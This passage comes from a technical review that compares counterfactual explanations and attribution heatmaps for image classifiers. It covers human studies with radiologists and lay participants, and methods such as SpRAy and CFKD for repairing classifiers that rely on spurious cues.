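$$P(\text{sufficient}) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{this woman, had she been old}) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[f(G(x, v)) = \text{old}\big]$$

Here $v$ is one of the combinations, and $G(x, v)$ is the picture generated with that combination to show the woman as old. The last factor is 1 if the classifier labels the picture old and 0 otherwise.

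| Generated picture of the woman as old | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|
| Neither grey hair nor glasses | Young |
| Grey hair | Old |
| Glasses | Old |
| Both | Old |

The score is therefore the probability that she would have grey hair, glasses or both if she were old, which is 0.121 under the causal model. So the classifier would probably still call this woman young, even in a picture drawn to make her old. Without the causal links, the score would be 0, because her hair would stay as it is and she would still have no glasses. Her score is unusually low compared with the average of 0.972 for changing "young" to "old" across the test images that the classifier called young.

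Bjøru and colleagues compared these counterfactual explanations with Grad-CAM on a few faces. For one man classified as young, the heatmap highlighted the chin, and for one woman it highlighted the area around the eyes. Neither heatmap shows which features of the chin or eyes led to the classification. The counterfactuals showed that grey hair would change the classification to old for the man but not the woman, and that glasses would not change it for either. The two methods' results are compatible, because Grad-CAM marks evidence for "young" in the existing picture, while the counterfactual adds evidence for "old". The comparison covers too few faces to show which method is more reliable.

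The average scores for changing a single concept are more informative. Grey hair alone changed "young" to "old" for 31.8 per cent of people, glasses alone for 0.2 per cent, and removing make-up alone for nobody. Grey hair changed the label for 58.0 per cent of men but only 18.1 per cent of women, so the effect of the same change seems to depend on the person's gender.

Make-up was among the attributes most strongly associated with youth in Goldwasser and Hooker's results, yet here removing it never changed the decision. The two studies explain different classifiers, so both results could be right. Another possible explanation is that make-up changes along with apparent age but has little effect of its own. A third is that make-up does affect the output, but never enough to change the decision by itself.

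TCAV, an older concept method, measures how often a small step towards a concept inside the network raises the score of a class. For a classifier of attractiveness, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 for women, meaning that the step almost always raised the class score. But adding arched eyebrows to the picture changed the decision for only 3.4 per cent of the young women the classifier had labelled unattractive. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV score also reflects concepts correlated with arched eyebrows. TCAV also counts every increase, however small, so a concept can have a high score and hardly ever change a decision.

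The generator remains a weak point. Its pictures of grey-haired people were worse than the others, probably because grey hair is rare in CelebA, and their poor quality may explain some of the changed decisions. The generator also treats age as either young or old. If someone looks almost old, adding glasses may also make them look slightly younger, because the generator redraws them as a typical young person. The score for glasses would then include an effect of age.

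### Cues that nobody listed

Both methods can describe a cue that can't be isolated in one region of the image, such as overall brightness or stain colour, but only if someone has first thought of it and listed it as an attribute.

In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's counterfactuals for a gender classifier, the search removed a person's hair below the ears. This was the most obvious change in the picture, but it got no score because CelebA has no label for hair length. In their summary over 100 faces, "wavy hair" was among the top attributes, apparently as a stand-in for long hair.

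An unlisted cue can also raise the score of a listed one. Bjøru and colleagues point out that if two features usually occur together and only one is listed, the generator may learn to change both whenever it changes the listed one. With "young" on the list and "grey hair" missing, it might add grey hair to every old face, and the hair's effect would count as an effect of age. They recommend a broad list, chosen without regard to what the classifier ought to use, and suggest that automated methods for finding concepts inside a network could supply candidates.

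Attribute lists are especially likely to omit spurious cues, because people tend to list features they consider relevant. None of CelebA's 40 attributes describes the copyright tag that Bender and colleagues added to the smile photographs. If a counterfactual changed the decision by removing that tag, the attribute scores could all be close to zero, but a difference image would show the tag's removal.

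## Radiologists, lay readers and synthetic animals: what people learn from each explanation

People still have to notice what an explanation shows and work out what it means. Most of the experiments so far left that step out, but several groups have tested people. Their studies measured different things, from confidence in a diagnosis to skill at predicting a classifier's answers, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others.

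### Two radiologists and 240 X-rays

Cohen and colleagues tested whether Gifsplanation, which animates a chest X-ray as the signs of disease fade, helps doctors notice when a classifier is wrong. They selected 240 X-rays, 40 for each of six findings that a classifier had reported. Half of the reports were false positives. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, saw every X-ray twice, once with three heatmaps (plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients) and once with the animation. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. With a perfect explanation, they would give every correct prediction a 5 and every false one a 1.

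With the animation, average confidence was 0.15 points higher for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points higher for false ones (p = 0.57). The first difference is statistically significant but small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the change from one viewing to the other (0.95).

To catch errors, a doctor needs to be much more confident in correct predictions than in false ones. The animation increased this difference in confidence by only 0.11 points. If we treat all 480 pairs of ratings as independent, the standard error is about 0.09, so chance could easily account for the increase.

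*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the same ratings by radiological finding and reports the largest improvements for two of the six findings. The last row of the table below follows from these figures and the overall averages.

| Finding | Change in confidence, correct predictions | Change, false predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air) | +0.23 | −0.03 |
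| Average of the other four | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

For the other four findings (an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung opacity and a collapsed lung), the animation made the radiologists slightly more confident whether or not the classifier was right. But the figure for each finding comes from 40 pairs of ratings and has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the differences between findings may be noise.

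The result for masses has a plausible cause. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device that doctors implant under the skin to deliver drugs, for a mass, and the animation made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrink. A precise heatmap could also have marked the port, but the gradient maps were speckled, and one radiologist complained that the pixels highlighted by integrated gradients were "all over the place".

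Both radiologists preferred the animation. One noticed that in some X-rays the classifier had correctly reported a mass without responding to large masses that were plainly visible. A confidence rating can't capture this insight into the classifier. The radiologists also rated whether the classifier was using the correct feature, and their ratings tended to be higher when the heatmap overlapped more with a doctor's outline of the disease.

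Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in false predictions to fall, and they worry that the explanations could make doctors overconfident. They add that some labels may have been wrong, in which case some "false" predictions were correct. The study also had only two readers, one of whom seems to have been a co-author, and no condition without explanations. The screen with the animation also showed a heatmap of the changes, so we can't tell how much of the small benefit came from the animation alone.

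### Lay readers and cloudy lungs

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects among people with no medical training. Their classifier separated healthy lungs from lungs with cloudy white areas, a typical sign of pneumonia, and was right 91.7 per cent of the time. Cloudiness is spread out, so heatmaps should explain it poorly.

They generated the counterfactuals with a cycle-GAN, as Eckstein and colleagues did for fly synapses, but they included the classifier in its training. For a healthy X-ray $x$, the generator $G$ incurs the penalty

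$$\big\| C(G(x)) - (0, 1) \big\|^2$$

where $C$ gives the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia". A matching penalty applies in the other direction. This raised the flip rate from 38 to 95 per cent. As with the retinal photographs, adding disease was easier than removing it (99.8 per cent against 87.2).

The penalty disappears only when the classifier is certain of the new class, so the generator pushes images well past the decision boundary and produces an exaggerated edit rather than the closest counterfactual. Mertes and colleagues chose this design to make the change clear to lay viewers, and they suspect that experts would find it overdone.

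The researchers recruited 122 people online and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw one kind of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME or LRP. The test used 12 X-rays, six of which the classifier had misclassified. For each X-ray, participants could move a slider to blend the original into the explanation. They then predicted the classifier's answer and were shown the actual one. Afterwards, they described what they thought the classifier based its predictions on and filled in questionnaires.

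The table shows how far the counterfactual group was ahead of each heatmap group. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier uses | 0.85 | 0.66 |
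| Confidence in their own predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Belief that they could detect pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

Only the first two rows measure understanding. An effect size of 1.5 is very large. It means that the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93 per cent of the other group. But people could still see the explanations while making their predictions, and a counterfactual can reveal the answer. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have answered "pneumonia", and if they become cloudier, "healthy". Participants who noticed this had learned that the classifier associates cloudiness with pneumonia, but they didn't have to judge how it would respond to an X-ray without an explanation.

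The heatmaps contained no such clue. Mertes and colleagues had removed the negative scores because these had confused people in a pilot study, and the remaining highlights fell in similar places for both classes. The prediction scores therefore probably overstate how much better the counterfactual group understood the classifier.

The descriptions are better evidence, because participants had to put the cue into words. They got one point for mentioning cloudiness as a sign of pneumonia and another for mentioning clear lungs as a sign of health. People who had seen heatmaps often wrote about the abdomen, the spine or the armpits instead, and got no points for it. The scoring assumes that the classifier relied on cloudiness, because cloudiness defined the classes in its training data. DeGrave and colleagues found COVID-19 classifiers that relied partly on the position of the shoulders, so some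 of these answers could have been right. But the generator could usually change the classifier's answer by changing how cloudy the lungs were, which supports the assumption.

Trust is harder to interpret because the classifier was wrong about half of the X-rays, so more trust was not necessarily better. The LIME group trusted the classifier almost as much as the counterfactual group did, despite predicting its answers much less accurately. Mertes and colleagues suggest that this trust may have been unjustified. The counterfactual group's extra confidence was more reassuring because it appeared only when their predictions were correct. They also felt less angry and more relaxed than the LRP group, but these feelings are weak evidence of what they had learned.

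### Peekies and Stretchies

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two animals for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* to avoid the problem of not knowing what a classifier uses. Each animal is made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. A program draws them with any leg position, body colour, block shape, posture and background colour.

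The researchers added two spurious cues to the training images. When the legs were in an ambiguous position, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. When the legs were clear, Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks. The background and posture were unrelated to the class. After training, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure its effect on the classifier.

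The classifier was an invertible network, which can also run backwards. It converts an image $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes a score $w \cdot z + b$. A counterfactual moves the features along the weights $w$ and converts them back into an image:

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the score changes. No separate image generator is involved, so a strange edit cannot come from one, as the dark patches on the chins of faces could have.

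Each of the 240 participants saw one of three displays. The first showed counterfactuals. The second was a baseline, a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. The third showed "concepts", groups of images with highlighted regions corresponding to patterns of activity inside the network. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The last three columns of the table give the percentage who judged correctly.

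| Attribute | Decisions flipped by changing it, per cent | Relevant? | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7 | Yes | 100 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Body colour | 7.1 | Yes | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 3.9 | Yes | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | 2.6 | No | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | about 3.5 | No | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Average | | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

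On average, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images (p = 0.44). This is sobering, because anyone who can run a classifier can sort images by its output. None of the other human studies described so far included such a baseline.

The counterfactuals did help people find the colour cue. In the sorted images, a blue animal could appear in a column of Stretchies, and many participants took a single exception as proof that colour didn't matter. A counterfactual shows one animal gradually changing colour as the score changes, which probably makes the trend easier to see.

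But the counterfactuals also made people more likely to think the background mattered. The edits changed the background by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for body colour and 0.662 for leg position. Twenty-one participants noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded the background was relevant. So even a small unnecessary change can mislead viewers, and most image generators make much larger ones.

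Attribution might help here. The method of Eckstein and colleagues multiplies each change by its effect on the classifier, which could have left the background faint. But it would not have separated colour from shape, which occupy the same pixels. The concept group had this difficulty. One participant wrote that the highlighted animal could mean colour, shape or rotation, and the group did worse than guessing. These concepts correlated only weakly with the classifier's score, so we can't conclude that a good heatmap would have failed as badly.

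Someone who said that the "irrelevant" background mattered was not completely wrong. Changing the background flipped 2.6 per cent of decisions, not much less than the 3.9 per cent for block shape. Sixt and colleagues count only shape as relevant because its effect had a consistent direction, while changing the background raised the score in some images and lowered it in others.

The comparison may slightly favour the counterfactuals. After reading the written answers, the researchers excluded people who had copied and pasted text or seriously misunderstood the instructions. This removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 in the group with sorted images. If counterfactuals are harder to understand, the accuracy of the remaining 62 people does not fully reflect that difficulty. The researchers also had not registered the tests for individual attributes in advance.

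### An ideal heatmap

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked how much heatmaps could help people who already knew some machine learning. They tested SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an "oracle", an artificial heatmap they drew using simple rules to help people find the right answer.

In the first task, participants had to choose the better of two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correctly labelled photographs. The other was trained on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled "bus or train", so it mostly detected the wrong vehicles. Participants chose which network to use at a station and which was more likely to be right about individual photographs. In the second task, they saw a photograph with a large region blurred and predicted whether the blur would change a network's decision.

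Forty-two participants completed both tasks in seven groups of about six. One group had no explanations. Of the other six groups, three saw heatmaps only with the 32 training examples, and three also saw them during the test. Removing heatmaps from the test prevents people from getting the answer directly from the explanation, which was the problem with *GANterfactual*. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

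| Explanation | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

After Im and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without explanations. The effect closest to significance was a harmful one, the fall to 48.9 per cent with SmoothGrad (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083). Each group had only six people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it doesn't show that heatmaps are useless.

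More surprisingly, people who had the oracle maps during the first task's test still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, even though the difference between the two networks' maps always indicated the right answer. They interpreted the highlights in very different ways. One participant who had seen the oracle in training decided that a network was detecting "long horizontal smears".

Im and colleagues also write that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but their data support this only for the oracle on the first task. There, 41.7 per cent of people with the oracle mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 16.7 per cent (one of six people) of those without explanations and 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

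On the second task, the explanations seem to have made the descriptions worse. If the network had found no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring part of it did not change the decision. Of the people without explanations, 83.3 per cent mentioned this simple pattern, compared with 33.3 per cent of those with the oracle and 12.5 per cent of those with the real heatmaps. Some people with Grad-CAM instead proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles and streaks of colour. The heatmaps may have drawn attention away from the networks' answers, which were enough to reveal the pattern.

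A much larger experiment also found that heatmaps can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 1,150 people recruited online. Some trained with control maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. They were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who had trained without any explanation. Some real attribution methods also highlight conspicuous features that the classifier ignores, so users might see similar maps in practice.

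### What clinicians do with heatmaps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals assessed explanations. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them and counterfactuals in only five. The median study had ten clinicians.

Clinicians often rated heatmaps as clear and trustworthy, but in the better studies the heatmaps rarely improved their diagnoses. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with a classifier's predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant, and 31 per cent of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were mistakes. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps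 during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

Heatmaps also seem to be poor protection against a classifier's errors. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores made them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so a poor attribution method can't account for this result.

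Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations, which they take to include counterfactuals, had the most consistently positive results. But they name *GANterfactual* as the strongest evidence for this, and few of its participants had ever worked in health care. They acknowledge that this limits what the study can show about clinicians. Cohen and colleagues studied radiologists and found a far smaller effect. The two studies also differ in their generators, tasks and measures, so expertise may not explain the difference.

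Two newer studies add some evidence from outside medicine. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, people learned subtle differences between classes better from edited pictures than from unpaired examples. This supports using counterfactuals for teaching, but the study tested whether people learned the classes, not whether they understood a classifier. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals, counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single one, feature-importance scores, and no explanation. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved understanding and trust over no explanation. The explanations were sentences, tables or visual displays, so the result may not apply to edited photographs.

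### Both explanations together

Nearly all of these studies treat heatmaps and counterfactuals as competing methods, even when participants see both at once. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), participants saw a photograph of a bird, an edited version with a different beak, and a Grad-CAM heatmap that highlighted both the beak and the wing. The study was meant to compare the edit with the heatmap, not to test whether people learn more from seeing both.

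*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing counterfactuals and attribution together. In its study, 24 people looked at a bird and an explanation of why a classifier had identified its species. The explanation was a heatmap, a list of concepts, or a set of similar image regions from the training data. In one version, participants could also edit the bird with six menus, for instance to turn a red wing blue, and watch the explanation and the predicted species change. Each participant tried all three explanations, with and without the menus, and said which parts of the bird mattered most and least.

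People found the editable version more informative but also overwhelming, and how well they thought they understood the classifier did not differ significantly. Half described the editing as confusing or hard to interpret, and 11 had trouble separating the effects of several edits. With six menus of two options each, there were 64 possible birds, each with its own prediction and explanation. Most people simplified the task on their own. In 61 of 72 trials, they tried one edit at a time and undid it before making the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend building this restriction into the software.

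Editing the image helped some people in a way that a static counterfactual might not. The list of concepts confused 16 participants, and six of them worked out what it meant by changing the bird and seeing how the list changed. Twenty of the 24 participants said that editing helped them understand the classifier's general reasoning. But Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people could keep editing until the explanation matched what they already believed, much like the confirmation bias that worried Sobieski and colleagues.

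This is still weak evidence about combining the methods. The explanations were mock-ups, which kept them consistent across participants but meant nobody was learning about a real classifier. Participants had only about two minutes with each one, and the main results are ratings and interviews, not scores on a test of understanding. The study also had no version that presented the edited bird and its new prediction without a heatmap or other attribution, so it can't show what attribution adds to a counterfactual.

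A proper test would compare at least four groups, shown no explanation, a heatmap, a counterfactual, or both. It would hide the explanations while participants predicted the classifier's answers on new images. None of these studies did this, and most had far too few people. Adding a heatmap to a counterfactual probably has a smaller effect than replacing one with the other, and a study needs about 175 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups.

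## Repairing misled classifiers: clustered heatmaps against counterfactual training images

Explanations can also help people repair a classifier that relies on a spurious cue. Repair is easier to test than human understanding, because a successful repair makes the classifier more accurate on images where the cue no longer predicts the class. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters heatmaps to find the training images that contain the cue, while counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds counterfactuals to the training data.

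### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, and it's easy to miss a cue that appears in only some of the images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced SpRAy in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Compare each pair of heatmaps, $h_i$ and $h_j$, and give the pair a similarity $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. Set it to zero if the two are not near neighbours.
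3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $S$. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each image a short list of coordinates.
4. Group images with similar coordinates, using a clustering algorithm or outlining the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot.
5. Inspect each group, decide which cue the classifier used there, and label the images accordingly.

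To see why step 3 helps, suppose the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them. $L$ then has two independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and both are constant within each group, so all the images in a group get the same coordinates. In practice the groups are weakly linked, so the coordinates within a group are only roughly the same.

SpRAy can also use attribution scores from a layer deep inside the network instead of pixel scores. Different channels in that layer may respond to colour and shape, even if both cover the same part of the picture. A program can sort the resulting maps even though people can't read them.

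Combining the cue label with the class puts each image in one of four groups, such as smiling faces with a bold watermark. Several repair methods need these group labels:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.
- P-ClArC finds a direction $v$ in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, and removes it. An image's features $a$ become $a - v\,(v \cdot (a - z))$, where $z$ is the average over images without the cue.
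- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty, $(v \cdot \nabla_a f)^2$, on how strongly the output responds to it.

### Retraining on counterfactuals with CFKD

CFKD grew out of a project to count follicles (egg cells and the cells around them) in slices of rat ovaries. A "primordial" follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells, while a "growing" one has more. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) report that LRP heatmaps did not highlight the extra cells. This suggested that the network was using something else, but the heatmaps didn't show what. Counterfactuals made the follicles larger or smaller, which suggested that the network was using size.

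They conclude that attribution may reveal only some spurious cues. That is plausible, since a heatmap can mark a follicle without showing that its size matters. But the comparison isn't direct, because the heatmaps explained a network that detects follicles on whole slides, while the counterfactuals explained a separate classifier trained on cut-out images.

CFKD has five steps:

1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual that the classifier puts in the other class.
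2. Show both pictures to a teacher, who decides whether the edit changed the feature that really defines the class.
3. If it did, discard the counterfactual. If it didn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original image's label.
4. Retrain the classifier, or only its last layer, on the enlarged dataset.
5. Generate counterfactuals for the validation images and record the share that the teacher accepts, called the feedback accuracy. Repeat the process if necessary and keep the classifier with the highest share.

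Suppose a classifier of smiles relies on a watermark that is usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. For a face that isn't smiling, the counterfactual might make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the picture to the training data as "not smiling". The data now contain another unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare before. CFKD can therefore work even when the original data have no such faces, whereas the other methods need them.

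Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because the validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation as the training images. In one of the 2023 experiments, validation accuracy fell while feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased test images both rose.

The teacher doesn't have to recognise the spurious cue. In that experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the cue was a shift in overall brightness of up to 24 grey levels out of 255. The changes in a counterfactual were sometimes hard to see, but a human teacher only had to judge whether the hair had changed colour. The human did about as well as an "oracle", a network trained on unbiased data that served as an automatic teacher. CFKD can thus help with subtle and distributed cues that a person would not notice in the pictures.

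Bender, Anders and colleagues also combined SpRAy's approach with counterfactuals. They represented each edit as the difference between the latent vectors of the original and the counterfactual, plotted these differences, and let a person reject whole clusters of edits at once. This teacher did about as well as the other two on the brightness cue, but it would probably do worse if the plot mixed different kinds of edits.

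Retraining on extra pictures might help whatever the teacher answers. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* with a teacher that answered at random, and the classifier's accuracy dropped to chance. That shows the answers matter, but the random teacher also put wrong labels into the training data. They also tested ordinary augmentation, a better control, which added pictures from the diffusion model without aiming them at the classifier's weaknesses. This raised accuracy on the synthetic squares only from 51.1 to 54.9 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for CFKD.

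### Nine tests with few counterexamples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender released *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compares the two approaches. The comparison isn't independent, because Bender developed CFKD and Delzer co-authored the 2025 paper. The two papers also report identical CFKD accuracies for the five tests they share.

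The study uses five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Stain colour, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Is the follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

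Delzer and Bender made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98 per cent of the images, which leaves two rare groups with eight training and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, only one class has the 98 to 2 imbalance and the other is evenly split, so there is one rare group. They used the 1,507 follicle images unchanged, and in these 83 per cent of the primordial follicles are small and 80 per cent of the growing ones are large.

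They trained one ResNet18 on each version and then tried to repair each model. The table shows average group accuracy in per cent, which weights all four groups equally, however rare. For methods that need group labels, each cell gives the result with the true labels first, then with SpRAy's labels. A dash means SpRAy produced no usable labels.

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
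|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 / – | 65.6 / – | 64.0 / – | 58.2 / – |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 / – | 74.4 / – | 73.0 / – | 73.1 / – |
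| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 / – | 77.1 / – | 77.2 / – | 76.9 / – |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 / – | 72.1 / – | 72.6 / – | 63.2 / – |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

CFKD does best in six of the nine tests. It adds an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC with the true labels. It is also the only method that helps much on blond hair.

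Small differences in this table mean little. On the symmetric squares, SpRAy mislabelled only three of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, probably because the validation set is tiny. When a rare group has two validation images, each one changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, so a search through many settings can easily select a poor classifier by chance.

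The setup also put DFR at a disadvantage. DFR is meant to use fresh data, but here it reused images that the network had already learned to classify perfectly, so it had almost nothing left to correct. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images instead of 32 and the network still misclassified some of them, it came within 1.2 points of CFKD.

CFKD also had privileged information, because its teacher was an oracle trained on data without the spurious correlation. With four counterfactuals per image, the oracle may have evaluated up to 4,000 pictures. Bender, Delzer and colleagues argue that the other methods still had the advantage because they received perfect group labels. Anyone with the data to train such an oracle could use it as the classifier, so in practice a human expert would have to evaluate the pictures.

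### Where SpRAy worked

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect on the squares, where the cue was background brightness, a distributed cue that heatmaps explain poorly to people. SpRAy did best with attribution scores from a middle layer of the network, so attribution can contain usable information about such a cue even when the heatmap is uninformative. Delzer and Bender found that a heatmap's readability was a poor guide to the quality of the clusters, since readable heatmaps of faces often gave useless clusters and poor-looking heatmaps of squares gave good ones.

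SpRAy could fail even when the cue was localised. On the symmetric smile data, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Delzer and Bender had expected SpRAy to do better, since a watermark was a standard example in the original SpRAy paper. But here every picture had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The rare groups may also have been too small to form recognisable clusters.

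On blond hair, SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version. Gender shows in many features, such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps may have had no common pattern. SpRAy often sorted the faces by background colour instead. In the tissue images, it picked out a few slides with a black bar across them.

SpRAy failed to find the cue that the researchers had chosen, but these groupings may reflect other cues that the classifier used and the researchers hadn't noticed. The black bar appeared only in images without cancer, and Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour was also correlated with hair colour in their small sample.

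The clustered heatmaps also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender outlined the groups by hand after trying many layers and settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

### Where CFKD fell short

On the asymmetric tissue data, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4 per cent, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause. Some counterfactuals changed the cells and others changed the stain. They looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who had no way to tell what a correct one should look like. A pathologist might have done better, but Eckstein and colleagues faced the same difficulty with fly synapses.

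CFKD also depends on the method that generates the counterfactuals. Bender, Delzer and colleagues replaced SCE, their usual generator, with older methods and measured average group accuracy again, in per cent:

| Dataset | Before the repair | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Tissue | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

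They conclude that SCE is essential for stable improvements. This seems right for tissue, since DiME and FastDiME made the classifier worse there. But ACE did as well as SCE on smiles, so a weaker search can sometimes find enough useful counterfactuals.

CFKD also took the most computing time of the methods compared, mainly because SCE needs nearly a minute per counterfactual. This made it impractical to try many settings when a repair failed.

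### Editing concepts instead of regions

Bender, Kunz and colleagues published the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE) in October 2026. It is meant to generate counterfactuals faster and to separate features that overlap. SCE works on regions of the picture, so it can't separate stain colour from tumour cells.

DiDAE edits the image's representation in a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. The model converts the picture into a vector $z$. A dictionary lists directions in the space of these vectors, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. To change concept $k$, DiDAE moves the vector along the direction $v_k$:

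$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the amount of the concept in the original image, and $c'_k$ is the highest or lowest amount in a set of validation images. A diffusion model then generates the image for $z'$, using stored noise from the original to preserve details such as pose and layout. Two concepts can have different directions even if they cover the same pixels, so DiDAE can in principle change the stain without changing the cells.

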